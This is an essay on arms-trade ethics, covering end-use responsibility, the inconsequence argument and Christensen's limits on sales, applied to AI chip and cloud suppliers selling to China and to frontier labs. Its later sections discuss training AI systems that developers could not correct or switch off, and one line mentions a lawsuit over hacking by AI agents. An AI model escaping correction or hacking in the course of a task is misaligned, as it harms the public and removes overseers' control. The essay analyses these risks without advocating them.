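# The ethics of the arms trade and end-use responsibility as a model for AI chip and cloud suppliers

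## How weapons and AI chips reach their users

The ethics of the arms trade concerns what the makers and sellers of weapons owe to the people their customers may harm. Much of it depends on end use, meaning what happens to the goods after the sale, and on the end user, whoever finally holds or operates them. Someone other than the seller nearly always decides to use the weapon, and philosophers, courts and governments have long disagreed about how far that decision reduces the seller's responsibility.

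Since late 2025, US politicians and technology executives have made the same comparison for AI hardware. The sellers are compute suppliers, companies that sell accelerators or rent out cloud capacity built on them. Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs, built to do the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The suppliers' customers include frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the most capable general models.

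### A typical arms sale

Suppose an air force wants guided bombs from a manufacturer in another country. The manufacturer rarely makes every part, so it buys guidance computers and other components from specialist firms. A broker may bring the buyer and the manufacturer together and settle the terms for a commission, without owning the bombs. Banks lend, insurers cover losses, and freight forwarders and carriers move the goods. *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, from the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, defines the arms sector to include all of these businesses, as well as the firms that maintain and repair the weapons afterwards.

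Before shipping weapons abroad, a manufacturer usually applies to its own government, the licensing state, for an export licence, which is permission for a particular sale. It also supplies an end-use certificate from the importing state's defence ministry. This is the buyer's signed undertaking about who will use the goods, for what, and whether the buyer may pass them on. Officials then weigh the risks under national law and, if the state has joined it, under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) of 2013, which obliges its parties to prohibit some transfers and assess the risks of the rest. If officials approve a sale of bombs, for example, the bombs go to the importing state and then to the end user, the squadron that will drop them.

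Exported bombs can cause harm in two ways. The first is diversion, in which the goods pass to a user or a use that the seller or licensing state did not authorise. For example, an officer might sell some of the bombs to a militia. The second is misuse by the authorised user, as when the squadron keeps the bombs and drops them on a market. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights takes its main example, the war in Yemen, from this second kind of harm. Two UN expert bodies found that some of the Coalition's airstrikes there were indiscriminate and might amount to war crimes. States had nevertheless continued to export arms for use in such conflicts. A certificate that truthfully names the end user offers little protection against what that user does with the weapons.

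### The compute chain

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI accelerators, sells its chips by several routes, which Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy servers containing the chips from builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Others buy through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors rarely deal with end customers. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world, and chips become difficult to trace once they reach these firms.

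A frontier lab can buy AI chips directly or rent time on them. Nvidia lists "AI model makers" among its direct customers, alongside distributors, server makers and cloud providers. When a lab rents, the cloud provider buys the chips, keeps them in its own data centre and sells the lab access over a network, so the lab can train a model on many thousands of chips without owning any. Arms dealers do not commonly keep weapons in their own armouries and sell customers remote use of them.

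Nvidia's data-centre business is now larger than the gaming business that made the company well known. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), data centres brought in $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026, and gaming brought in $16.0 billion.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on where the chips are going and who controls the buyer. In the United States, the decision belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced accelerators to China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. It also needs one to sell them to a buyer elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)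 reminded exporters in May. The embargo list has more than twenty countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). US chip controls therefore take part of their list of restricted destinations from arms law.

Since November 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters also need a licence for chips that they know will go into data centres renting large volumes of compute (processing capacity for AI) to companies from those same places. The rule adds a licence requirement for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this last requirement if the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's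 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Ordinary commercial sales to many other friendly countries need no licence.

Export officials don't review domestic sales. When Nvidia supplies a cloud provider in Virginia, and the provider rents the capacity to a lab in San Francisco, nothing leaves the country. Such sales are a large part of the trade. Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for 69% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, though some of them will have put their chips in data centres abroad.

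### How the comparison entered public debate

In Congress, the comparison began with how sales are reviewed. On December 19, 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he said would give Congress oversight of chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, traced its procedure to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would have to send each proposed licence to Congress, which would then have 30 days to block it by joint resolution.

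Meanwhile the Trump administration was loosening the rules. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, a powerful accelerator though not the company's newest.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticized the policy at the World Economic Forum in Davos a few days later. "I think this is crazy," he told an interviewer. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported the remark on January 20. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) quotes him at greater length, adding that it was like boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

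Amodei's remark was more striking because Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia and Microsoft had said two months earlier that they planned to invest up to a combined $15 billion in the company. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs that want the same hardware, so Amodei had a commercial interest in whether they could buy it. So did Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who called the comparison "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

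Mast's committee advanced the bill the day after Amodei spoke, and by early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with two other chip bills, to the annual defence bill. The attached version would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

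Mast's comparison is the more useful of the two for working out what a seller owes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, so there is no lawful trade in them and no established practice for deciding which customers a decent seller would accept. By contrast, governments approve conventional arms sales every week and refuse some, and sellers have had to explain themselves after approved sales went badly.

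### The adversary case and the domestic-lab case

Mast and Amodei both worried that China would turn American hardware into military power. In this adversary case, a supplier sells compute that may reach a hostile state, or fails to stop others from reselling it. People disagree sharply about how dangerous such sales are, and about whether refusing them would only speed up China's own chip industry. But the worry is familiar from the arms trade, and the tools of arms control fit it because it involves a border, a list of countries, a licensing office and a type of buyer whom the seller is supposed to keep away from the goods.

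Comparing chips with weapons also raises a question that neither of them addressed: if accelerators are dangerous enough to deserve the comparison, are the ones sold to Anthropic dangerous too? In the domestic-lab case, a supplier sells compute to a lawful company in its own country, and the company uses it as promised, to build more capable AI. The danger comes from that intended use, because a model might help somebody make a biological weapon or act on its own in ways its developers cannot stop. In the worst case, the harm would reach people everywhere, including the staff of the lab and the supplier. Some sales raise both worries, since a frontier lab in China could lose control of a model just as one in California could.

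The domestic-lab case is the harder of the two, though not necessarily the more serious. Most end-use controls exist to catch buyers who break their promises, but a lab could sign an end-use certificate that said "training frontier models", do exactly that, and still cause the harm. The nearest arms example is an air force that drops the bombs it bought on the wrong people. The comparison is imperfect because that air force has violated the laws of war, while a lab that trains a risky model may have broken no law.

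There is also no official who examines and approves a cloud provider's rentals to an American lab. An arms manufacturer can at least cite that kind of approval, whatever it turns out to be worth. A cloud provider that refuses a lab on safety grounds substitutes its own judgment for the law's. This would leave a handful of private companies deciding who may do AI research, which should worry even people who think the research is dangerous.

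AI suppliers also have less evidence about what their buyers might do. An arms exporter can study how a buyer fought its last war, but no lab has a record of causing catastrophes, and informed people differ enormously over how likely one is. The same training run may also produce a medical tool that nobody would want to hold back. Still, a supplier to a frontier lab would find it difficult to plead ignorance of the risks. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's report, has also covered a lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI over hacking by its AI agents, and a public filing in which Anthropic acknowledged that its models pose serious risks, an admission few arms buyers make in writing about their purchases.

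### What "responsible" can mean

Arguments about sellers often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean that the seller acted wrongly and deserves blame. Blame depends a good deal on what the seller knew or should have known, and on whether it had a reasonable alternative. Contributing to the harm is not enough, which is why hardly anyone would blame the miners who supplied the copper for a missile's wiring, even though they helped to bring about the explosion.

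Responsibility can mean legal liability, so that a court or an agency may impose a penalty or order compensation. Under US export rules, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Warning signs in a transaction, which BIS calls red flags, create a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not deliberately avoid learning information that would give it such knowledge.

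It can also mean obliged to take precautions, by checking the customer, attaching conditions or keeping watch after delivery. This obligation exists before any harm occurs, and even if none ever does. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights uses this sense when it calls on arms companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a company's process for finding, preventing and answering for business-related harm to people. The Working Group says a company's responsibility to respect human rights "exists independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations.

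Legal liability, blame and a duty to take precautions do not always coincide. A manufacturer with a valid licence may face no penalty for selling to a government it knows is shelling civilians, yet deserve a great deal of blame. A distributor deceived by forged paperwork that would have fooled anyone may deserve no blame, but still have a duty to check more carefully next time. Export law creates no liability for a company that rents compute to a domestic frontier lab, and nobody can be to blame for a catastrophe that has not happened. But the company still has to decide, each time it signs a contract, whether it ought to take precautions.

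## Whether selling weapons can be morally permissible

A duty to take precautions over a sale makes sense only if the sale is permissible. Some campaigners think selling weapons never is, and want to end the trade. Philosophers have written little on the question, but James Christensen's *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015) defends some arms sales by appealing to a right that hardly anyone disputes.

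### The argument from the right to security

The argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to physical safety, which includes rights not to be killed, tortured or assaulted.
2. This right gives each state a duty to protect its citizens.
3. In any realistic situation a state needs weapons to do so, because it has to deter or repel armed criminals, terrorists and hostile regimes.
4. Some states cannot make enough good weapons and have to import them. Others could make their own, but would do better to buy abroad and put their factories to other uses.
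5. A state can buy weapons only if somebody may sell them, so some sales are permissible.

A country that cannot make its own weapons has a stronger claim to buy them than one that can, because a ban on the trade would leave its people exposed to attack. But for most of the twentieth century the largest exporters sold mainly to developed countries, which could presumably have made what they bought. Christensen defends those sales by arguing that if a state may build a tank, it may buy one instead.

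Some arms sales are permissible because weapons can keep people safe. This defence does not support a general freedom to sell, because it does not apply when a particular weapon or buyer mostly makes people less safe.

### Weapons that nobody should use

Some weapons threaten people who are not legitimate targets, however carefully a soldier uses them. Christensen's examples are nerve gas, which can drift far from the battlefield, and landmines, which keep killing long after a war has ended. If it is wrong for anyone to use such a weapon, he argues, it is also wrong to sell it, because the seller enables the wrongful use and profits from it. He allows that nuclear weapons complicate this argument, because using one is surely wrong but threatening to use one might be permissible if the threat makes nuclear war less likely. He therefore suggests that a state may not sell nuclear weapons unless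 it can be reasonably sure that the buyer will never use them.

The principle is hard to fault, but people have to agree about which weapons it covers, and they no longer agree about landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty while its war lasts. Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026) reports that Finland is moving to restart production at home, and Zaghloul's *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (2026) reports that it plans to spend €100 million on a million mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes Finland's change of mind above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and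 tactics, based on the war in Ukraine.

Finland is therefore appealing to the same right that Christensen used to rule out landmines. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, warns of civilian casualties. The worry is serious, since mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to a count cited by Global Rift. A defender of the plan might answer that mines in a mapped and fenced strip along a border are less dangerous than mines scattered over farmland. If that answer is good enough, using landmines is not always wrong, and a manufacturer has to ask how its customer will lay them. If it isn't, a Finnish manufacturer should refuse the order, even though it comes from its own elected government.

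### Buyers who oppress

Christensen also limits who may buy weapons. A regime that kills or tortures its own people, or attacks its neighbours, violates the right that was supposed to justify its weapons. A state that arms such a regime becomes complicit, meaning it shares responsibility for the regime's wrongs. He thinks private companies have the same duty to refuse such sales and that states may force them to comply.

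Governments find it difficult to keep to a rule like this. In *Ethics and Arms Sales* (The Strategy Bridge, 2016), US Air Force officer Rob Arnett proposes that officials judge each buyer by the traditional conditions for a just war, which include a competent government, a just cause and proportionate force. In his view, Nigeria failed this test in 2014, when the United States refused to sell it attack helicopters to fight the Boko Haram insurgency. Nigeria's security forces were torturing and killing people, generally with impunity. Yet Arnett presents the $30 billion sale of F-15s to Saudi Arabia, which the United States approved in 2011, as an example of the flexibility that policy needs, even though he calls the Saudi government authoritarian. If governments set the rule aside whenever a buyer is useful, it won't protect many people.

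States usually excuse arms sales to oppressive regimes on the grounds that they owe protection to their own citizens and the regime may help provide it. After September 11, 2001, the United States increased arms supplies to several repressive governments because they could help it fight terrorists. Christensen doubts this benefit, since arming a regime can win recruits for the terrorists who oppose it. Citizens also don't have a right to as much security as possible. A wealthy mother in a safe neighbourhood should lock the doors at night, but she doesn't owe her child a guard to patrol the house. The exporting state would also have to show that it had no acceptable alternative to the sale.

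Even if the state can show all this, Christensen denies that it may arm the regime. He compares the state to someone who gets caught in unforeseeable traffic on the way to a friend's wedding. The guest may not run red lights to arrive on time, because the duty was only to set out in good time and travel by permissible means. In the same way, a state owes its citizens whatever security it can provide without wronging other people.

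One could object that a missed wedding matters too little for a fair comparison. A driver with a dying passenger may take risks that a late wedding guest may not, and a terrorist attack is more like the passenger's death than a missed wedding. Christensen accepts the point about the driver, but only because the extra danger is limited and the driver still has to take care. He then imagines a mother who kills someone so that her child can have the victim's heart. She takes one life and saves one, so the harm is proportionate, but she obviously may not do it. He thinks arming Uzbekistan after 2001 was wrong for the same reason, since its security forces systematically tortured detainees, using methods that included suffocation and electric shock.

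The transplant example supports a weaker conclusion than Christensen wants. The mother does the killing herself and needs the victim dead, whereas an exporter doesn't need anyone to suffer. Many arms exporters merely foresee that their customers may harm people, as Christensen himself points out in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020). If rebels destroyed the weapons on delivery, these exporters would still have their money. The driver example is a better comparison, because the driver also foresees a danger without intending it. It supports a more modest rule, under which a state may expose outsiders to some extra risk for its citizens' sake, but may not help a regime that is almost certain to torture people.

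Christensen later softened the limit. In *Arming the Outlaws*, Christensen (2019) argues that an "outlaw state", his term for an oppressive or aggressive regime, can also be a victim of aggression. When it fights off an invader, it may protect its citizens, even if its rulers care only about keeping power. In The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified?*, he gives the example of American arms for the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which helped the Red Army resist Nazi Germany, a worse regime. But he insists on comparing each transfer with the alternatives, and weapons usually compare badly because the regime can use them against its own people or let others obtain them, and the supplier cannot take them back. He therefore keeps a strong presumption against arming such states, which an emergency can occasionally override.

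### The abolitionist case

The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British organisation, wants to end the international arms trade. It holds that the arms business harms human rights, security and economic development, and that governments should use more of their resources to address causes of insecurity such as inequality and climate change.

An abolitionist need not be a pacifist. Oxford University Press's *Are militaries justified in existing?* (2020), an essay linked to Ned Dobos's book *Ethics, Security, and The War-Machine*, compares an army to a gun in the home. Shooting an intruder can be justified, but many people still think that nobody should keep a gun for that, because one member of the family may turn it on another, stray bullets may hit bystanders, and the owner may use it too readily. Armies carry similar dangers: there have been 232 successful military coups in 94 countries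 since 1950, an army can frighten a nervous neighbour into attacking, and even decent governments use their armies too often. If these dangers outweigh the protection armies provide, then Christensen is wrong to say that states need weapons to keep their citizens safe.

A person can accept that some wars are justified and still object to armed states and a conditional arms trade, just as someone can accept shooting an intruder and still object to keeping a gun at home. A writer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog disagrees, making the common argument that anyone who accepts that some wars are justified should also accept armed states and a conditional arms trade.

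Ukraine is a hard case for abolitionists. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine could not make nearly enough weapons to defend itself. A year later CAAT condemned the invasion and declared solidarity with Ukrainians in their resistance, but it opposed "endless arms supplies" and called for a negotiated peace. It had good reason to fear a long war that might turn nuclear, but it did not explain why Russia would have negotiated with a country it could have occupied instead.

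Abolitionists can reply that nobody would need to import weapons if nobody had any. Christensen answers that no state can bring about universal disarmament, and that a state that secretly kept its arsenal, or rearmed later, would have the others at its mercy. A manufacturer that received an order from Ukraine, for example, had to decide whether to fill it while Russia was still armed.

CAAT also thinks it wrong that arms companies profit from the war. But companies that sell locks and burglar alarms also profit from injustice, as Christensen points out, and nobody proposes to abolish them. Critics have a stronger case against the way the industry actually operates. In *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?*, Edmund Byrne argues that arms procurement mainly benefits companies that need revenue, not citizens who need protection, and that many weapons never go to states. Even if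 he is right, this is a reason to regulate the industry, as he recommends, and not to forbid every sale.

### Selling to whoever can pay

At the other extreme, Duncan MacIntosh, in *The Sniper and the Psychopath* (2023), argues that the world is often better off with arms sellers who don't ask whether their customers deserve to win. In his opening parable, a sniper has wounded a soldier and shoots each comrade who runs to help, but the rest of the platoon can't bear to leave the wounded man behind. One of them, a psychopath who only wants to get home, kills him, and the others escape. MacIntosh thinks this may be the best result available, partly because nobody with a conscience had to do the killing. He suggests that arms makers provide a similar benefit by building weapons for profit so that other people don't have to.

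MacIntosh then defends selling to anyone with the money. He argues that in some wars neither side is clearly right, and a victory for either would be better than endless killing, so the seller may as well let the ability to pay determine the winner. He also thinks that money is a rough sign of merit. Societies with human rights, the rule of law and little corruption tend to grow rich, so the side that can afford the best weapons is probably the better side. He trusts this sign more than a seller's moral judgement, which religion, tribal loyalty and self-interest can distort.

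A brutal regime that discovers valuable natural resources is an obvious problem for this view. MacIntosh replies that such regimes attract few allies and that better, richer societies eventually overwhelm them, though he admits he is not sure how to define "eventually". Ukraine is also a hard case for him. In 2022 Russia, a major oil exporter, could far outspend Ukraine, so an arms dealer who followed his rule would have armed Russia. Ukraine did find wealthy allies, as he would predict, but those allies also forbade their own companies to arm Russia, which is the kind of moral discrimination he tells sellers to avoid.

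MacIntosh considers conceding that perhaps sellers should refuse evil buyers after all, except in wars where neither side has a clear claim to win. He then offers a second reply, that evil societies are by definition worse at producing wealth. The concession is the better position, and it would bring him fairly close to Christensen. The parable also makes arms sellers look better than they are, because the wounded soldier would have died anyway, while most of the people a rich tyrant bombs would otherwise have lived.

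### What could justify selling compute

Selling AI accelerators needs less justification than selling bombs. Christensen calls weapons "other-affecting" products because people buy them for what they do to others, whereas people buy a pizza or a novel mainly for what it does for them. Compute has many innocent uses, such as weather forecasting and drug research, and a company doesn't have to invoke the right to security to sell it for those.

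If a frontier training run puts outsiders in serious danger, the supplier needs some idea of what the run is for and whether that purpose justifies the danger. One possible justification adapts Christensen's argument: states must protect their citizens, they will need advanced AI to do so against rivals who have it, and the labs that build it need chips. This is a reasonable case for supplying a government's cyber-defence programme. It fits a commercial lab less well, because the lab has no comparable duty to protect the public and may be training its model mainly to sell subscriptions.

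Christensen's replies about arming oppressors also apply here. Someone would have to show that the new model would make citizens safer and not just push rivals to move faster, that citizens lacked adequate security without it, and that no less dangerous option would be enough.

A supplier might point instead to the medical and economic benefits of frontier models. Whether this justifies the sale depends on whether the lab is more like the driver with the dying passenger or the mother who takes a stranger's heart. Like the driver, the lab doesn't want to hurt anyone. The people it endangers may also share in the benefits, whereas the mother's victim gets nothing. But the driver may speed only if the extra danger is limited and he still watches the road. A lab that could meet both conditions would have a good defence, and so would its supplier. Because the size of the danger is disputed, a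 lab's defence depends heavily on how careful it is.

In the adversary case, the buyer's identity matters more. Selling accelerators to an oppressive state's security services may strengthen them against dissidents, which Christensen counts among the ways arms sales contribute to oppression, but selling the same chips to a hospital in that country may not. So besides considering the government's character, a supplier has to find out who will hold the chips and how easily the government could take them.

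MacIntosh's rule is especially ill-suited to AI because selling to the highest bidder would send the most compute to the labs with the most money, and investors may reward speed more than caution. His confidence that better societies eventually prevail also depends on the world getting another chance, which it might not get after losing control of a sufficiently powerful model.

### Training a system that nobody can control

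Nearly everything people do with accelerators is harmless, so they don't belong on a list with nerve gas. A supplier could still refuse to enable one particular use, most plausibly training a system that could do enormous harm and that its developers could not correct or switch off.

An AI system that no one controls closely resembles Christensen's forbidden weapons. Its harm could spread anywhere, last indefinitely, and fall on people who had done nothing to make themselves targets. Every lab and government would have the same reason not to build one. The exception for nuclear deterrence wouldn't help, because a government cannot safely hold such a system in reserve as it can a nuclear warhead.

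The best reply is that all of this is true but gives a supplier no guidance. No sensible lab sets out to build something it cannot control. A chemist can recognise nerve gas before it is sold, but developers may find out only during or after training whether a model will stay under control. When the supplier signs the contract, there is only a risk of losing control, and the supplier can know that this would be terrible without knowing how large a risk to accept.

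This is a strong objection, but a distinction Christensen draws about arms sales partly answers it. An exporter may have good evidence that a sale will do harm, go ahead, and find that the sale made no difference. The sale was then permissible given the facts but wrong given the evidence. By the same reasoning, a lab may act wrongly if it trains a very powerful system without good evidence that it can control the system, even if the system turns out to be perfectly obedient. A lab can know that it lacks this evidence, and a supplier can ask about it before the training run begins.

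Because the rule is no longer absolute, somebody has to decide how powerful a system must be for the rule to apply and how much evidence is enough, and the labs will not all agree with their critics. Landmines were much easier to define. In 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty against them, and five countries have since left because they felt threatened. Finland was one of them, and Zaghloul sees its reversal as a reason to question its campaign for global control of AI. Compute suppliers have no such treaty to cite. They could most confidently defend a narrow rule against supplying a training run when the lab's own evidence suggests that it would lose control of the result.

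## The argument that someone else would sell anyway

A supplier that refuses a dangerous order may achieve nothing, because the customer can often buy the same goods elsewhere. Arms exporters have relied on this point for decades. Christensen calls it the inconsequence argument. Applied to an oppressive regime, it runs as follows:

1. If this seller refuses, another seller will supply the same weapons.
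2. So the regime's victims will be no worse off if this seller goes ahead.
3. A sale that leaves nobody worse off is permissible.
4. So this seller may go ahead.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist wishes the country would drop the research, but knows that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. At the time, people were defending British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that the argument would also excuse working as a hired killer or a police torturer, because somebody else can always be found to do the job.

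Ministers still use this argument. In September 2014, Hong Kong's police fired tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters, and it emerged that a British company had supplied the gas with the government's approval. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point". "They could buy CS gas from the US," he said. The trade was small. Campaign Against Arms Trade's *UK must end all tear gas sales to Hong Kong* (2014) reported six licences since 2010, worth £180,000 in total. An MP complained in the Commons that Hammond's answer should not pass for a responsible licensing policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 22nd October 2014* (2014). The next year, the government approved unlimited sales of tear gas to Hong Kong by one British firm. In June 2019, as a much larger protest movement grew, it stopped issuing new licences for crowd-control equipment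 but did not revoke existing ones. Hammond's reasoning applied equally then if other countries were still selling the gas.

### What the seller knew

Hammond could have meant a retrospective defence, that the sale was permissible because it made no difference, or a prospective one, that officials had good reason before the sale to expect it would make none.

Christensen uses two imaginary cases to show why the retrospective defence is not enough. In *Evidence*, a seller ignores strong evidence that no rival offers the same weapons on the same terms, then learns that rivals did. The sale did no extra harm, but only by luck. In *Ignorance*, the evidence would have supported the sale, but the official who approved it never looked. Christensen thinks this official also acted wrongly. People buy weapons to affect other people, and they usually choose a supplier because it offers something its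 rivals don't. An official should therefore presume that arming an oppressive regime will make a difference until the evidence shows otherwise.

This puts the burden of proof on the seller, who needs to find out how much the buyer wants and by when. The seller also needs to know whether other suppliers can deliver that much in time, at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. Britain could not have answered such questions about Hong Kong after 2015, because its open licence set no limit on quantity and the government kept no record of the value of the sales.

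### Jim and the jellybeans

Even if the seller has done this work and a rival really would fill the order, the moral claim in step 3 still needs a defence. Philosophers have tested it on a story by Bernard Williams, in which a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldiers offer to spare nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams said that the answer is not obvious, but he did not say that Jim should refuse.

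Many people who reject the idea that only results matter still think it is permissible for Jim to shoot. Part of the reason is that the villager will die whatever Jim does. If the soldiers asked him to kill somebody from the next village, whom they had no plans to harm, many of the same people would say it was wrong, even though he would save more lives than he took. So it can matter morally that a harm would have happened anyway.

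In Victor Tadros's version of the story, the soldier means to kill only one villager, and Jim will get some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste if he does the killing instead. The villager is no worse off, yet Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill. An exporter who arms a tyrant is more like this Jim than the original one, because the sale saves nobody and earns the exporter a profit.

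The comparison is harsh on exporters in one respect, since Jim intends a death and most exporters only foresee one. Some sellers also have more at stake than jellybeans. Glover imagines his scientist with a large family to feed and almost no chance of other work, and accepts that taking the weapons job might then be justified. But the jellybean case shows that step 3 is false as it stands. The inevitability of a harm may help to excuse someone pursuing an important good, as Jim is when he saves nineteen people, but it does not excuse someone who merely wants the reward.

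Glover distrusts people who refuse to take part in evil whatever the consequences. In his view, if Jim let nineteen people die to avoid killing someone himself, he would care too much about his own virtue. This criticism is fair when a refusal leads to deaths, but it doesn't apply if Jim turns down the jellybeans, because that refusal leaves nobody else worse off.

### What a replaceable sale can still change

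Step 1 is rarely strictly true, even when a rival is ready to sell. An extra seller adds competition, which lowers prices. In Christensen's example, if Britain undercuts the United States on weapons for Bahrain, the Bahraini government can buy more of them or spend the savings on something else. A buyer's second choice is also likely to be less effective, slower to arrive or more expensive.

A seller also loses influence by selling. Glover argues that a scientist who turns down weapons work on principle makes such work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These small effects can spiral, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. He admits that an obscure scientist would change very little, whereas someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might change a lot. By this reasoning, a company that dominates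 its market is less able than a small one to claim that its refusal would make no difference, because rivals and governments notice what it refuses to sell.

A different objection is that the seller exploits the victims. Christensen notes that a funeral director also profits from misfortune, but by easing it, while the arms seller profits by supplying the means of abuse. Rendall (2015) argues similarly in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference* that even if rich countries' emissions leave the victims of climate change no worse off than they would otherwise have been, those countries gain at the victims' expense and owe them compensation. An arms company that took this seriously would have to give up much of its profit, which would remove most of its reason to sell.

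Christensen's own reply concerns what he calls expressed harm. People who live under a brutal regime may reasonably take a foreign arms sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them, and that insult hurts them. A regime that buys its tear gas from Britain does not buy the same gas from the United States, so one sale replaces another. But several countries can offer arms to the same regime at once, and each offer is a further insult. Britain, for example, courted Bahrain and Saudi Arabia by inviting their delegations to a London arms fair.

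A seller might protest that it means no insult. Christensen distinguishes a conditional seller, which sells only when the sale is unlikely to make a difference, from an unconditional seller, which would sell regardless. The unconditional seller is callous even when a particular sale does no harm. The conditional seller may not be callous, but the victims cannot know its motives and have little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. Christensen suggests that Britain might have persuaded them by giving a large share of its tear-gas earnings to Hong Kong's democracy movement.

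Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can accept most of these replies, because lower prices, better weapons, lost influence and hurt feelings are all outcomes. Exploitation is harder for them to condemn if it leaves nobody worse off. They disagree about *Ignorance*. Those who judge the way a decision is made can condemn the official, while those who judge only actual results can criticise his attitude but not the sale.

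Expressed harm is the most original of the replies but probably the least important in practice. The offer to sell does insult victims, but the insult is minor compared with torture, and many victims will never hear of the offer. Christensen himself says expressed harm does not settle whether a sale is wrong. Price, quality and timing usually matter more, and a seller can at least try to estimate them.

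### Huang's case for selling to China

In April 2026, Jensen Huang, who was then Nvidia's chief executive and resigned that November, made a version of the inconsequence argument in *Jensen Huang*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and was withholding it from the public while companies fixed them. Patel asked whether selling chips to China would help Chinese labs build a similar model. Huang replied that the kind and amount of compute behind Mythos was "abundantly available in China". He said that Huawei had shipped millions of chips and that China had enough spare energy to make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

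He also argued that selling would benefit the United States. Software developers prefer hardware that many other people use, and switching is slow and expensive. By Huang's count, half the world's AI developers are in China, and Chinese companies contribute more open models, which anyone can download and run, than those of any other country. If these developers have to work on Huawei's chips, their models will run best on those chips. Customers in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia who adopt the models will then have a reason to buy the hardware as well. Meanwhile, Huawei will have grown large in a home market without its strongest competitor. Huang thought the United States had already lost its telecommunications industry through bad policy and was about to repeat the mistake. He agreed, though, that American customers should get the best chips, the most chips and the first chance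 to buy.

Jack Barry, a defence-technology investor, thinks that Huang evaded Patel's question but still takes this argument seriously. In *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit* (2026), he accepts that losing the Chinese market has a real cost, which appealing to national security does not address.

Huang's two arguments are strongest together. If Nvidia's chips only replace Huawei's, China has no more compute than before, and the United States gains the revenue and the developers. Patel objected that Huang was claiming both that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips because they were better and that they would do the same things without them. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why the companies would buy from Huawei, but not why they would have as much compute.

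Nvidia's chips replace Huawei's only to the extent that Huawei would have sold more without the competition. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make and its customers want more, Nvidia's chips add to China's supply. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and Chinese lab leaders who said that a lack of computing power was holding them back. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will not stop Chinese AI, because labs such as DeepSeek find more efficient methods and smugglers bring in chips, but it accepts that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have.

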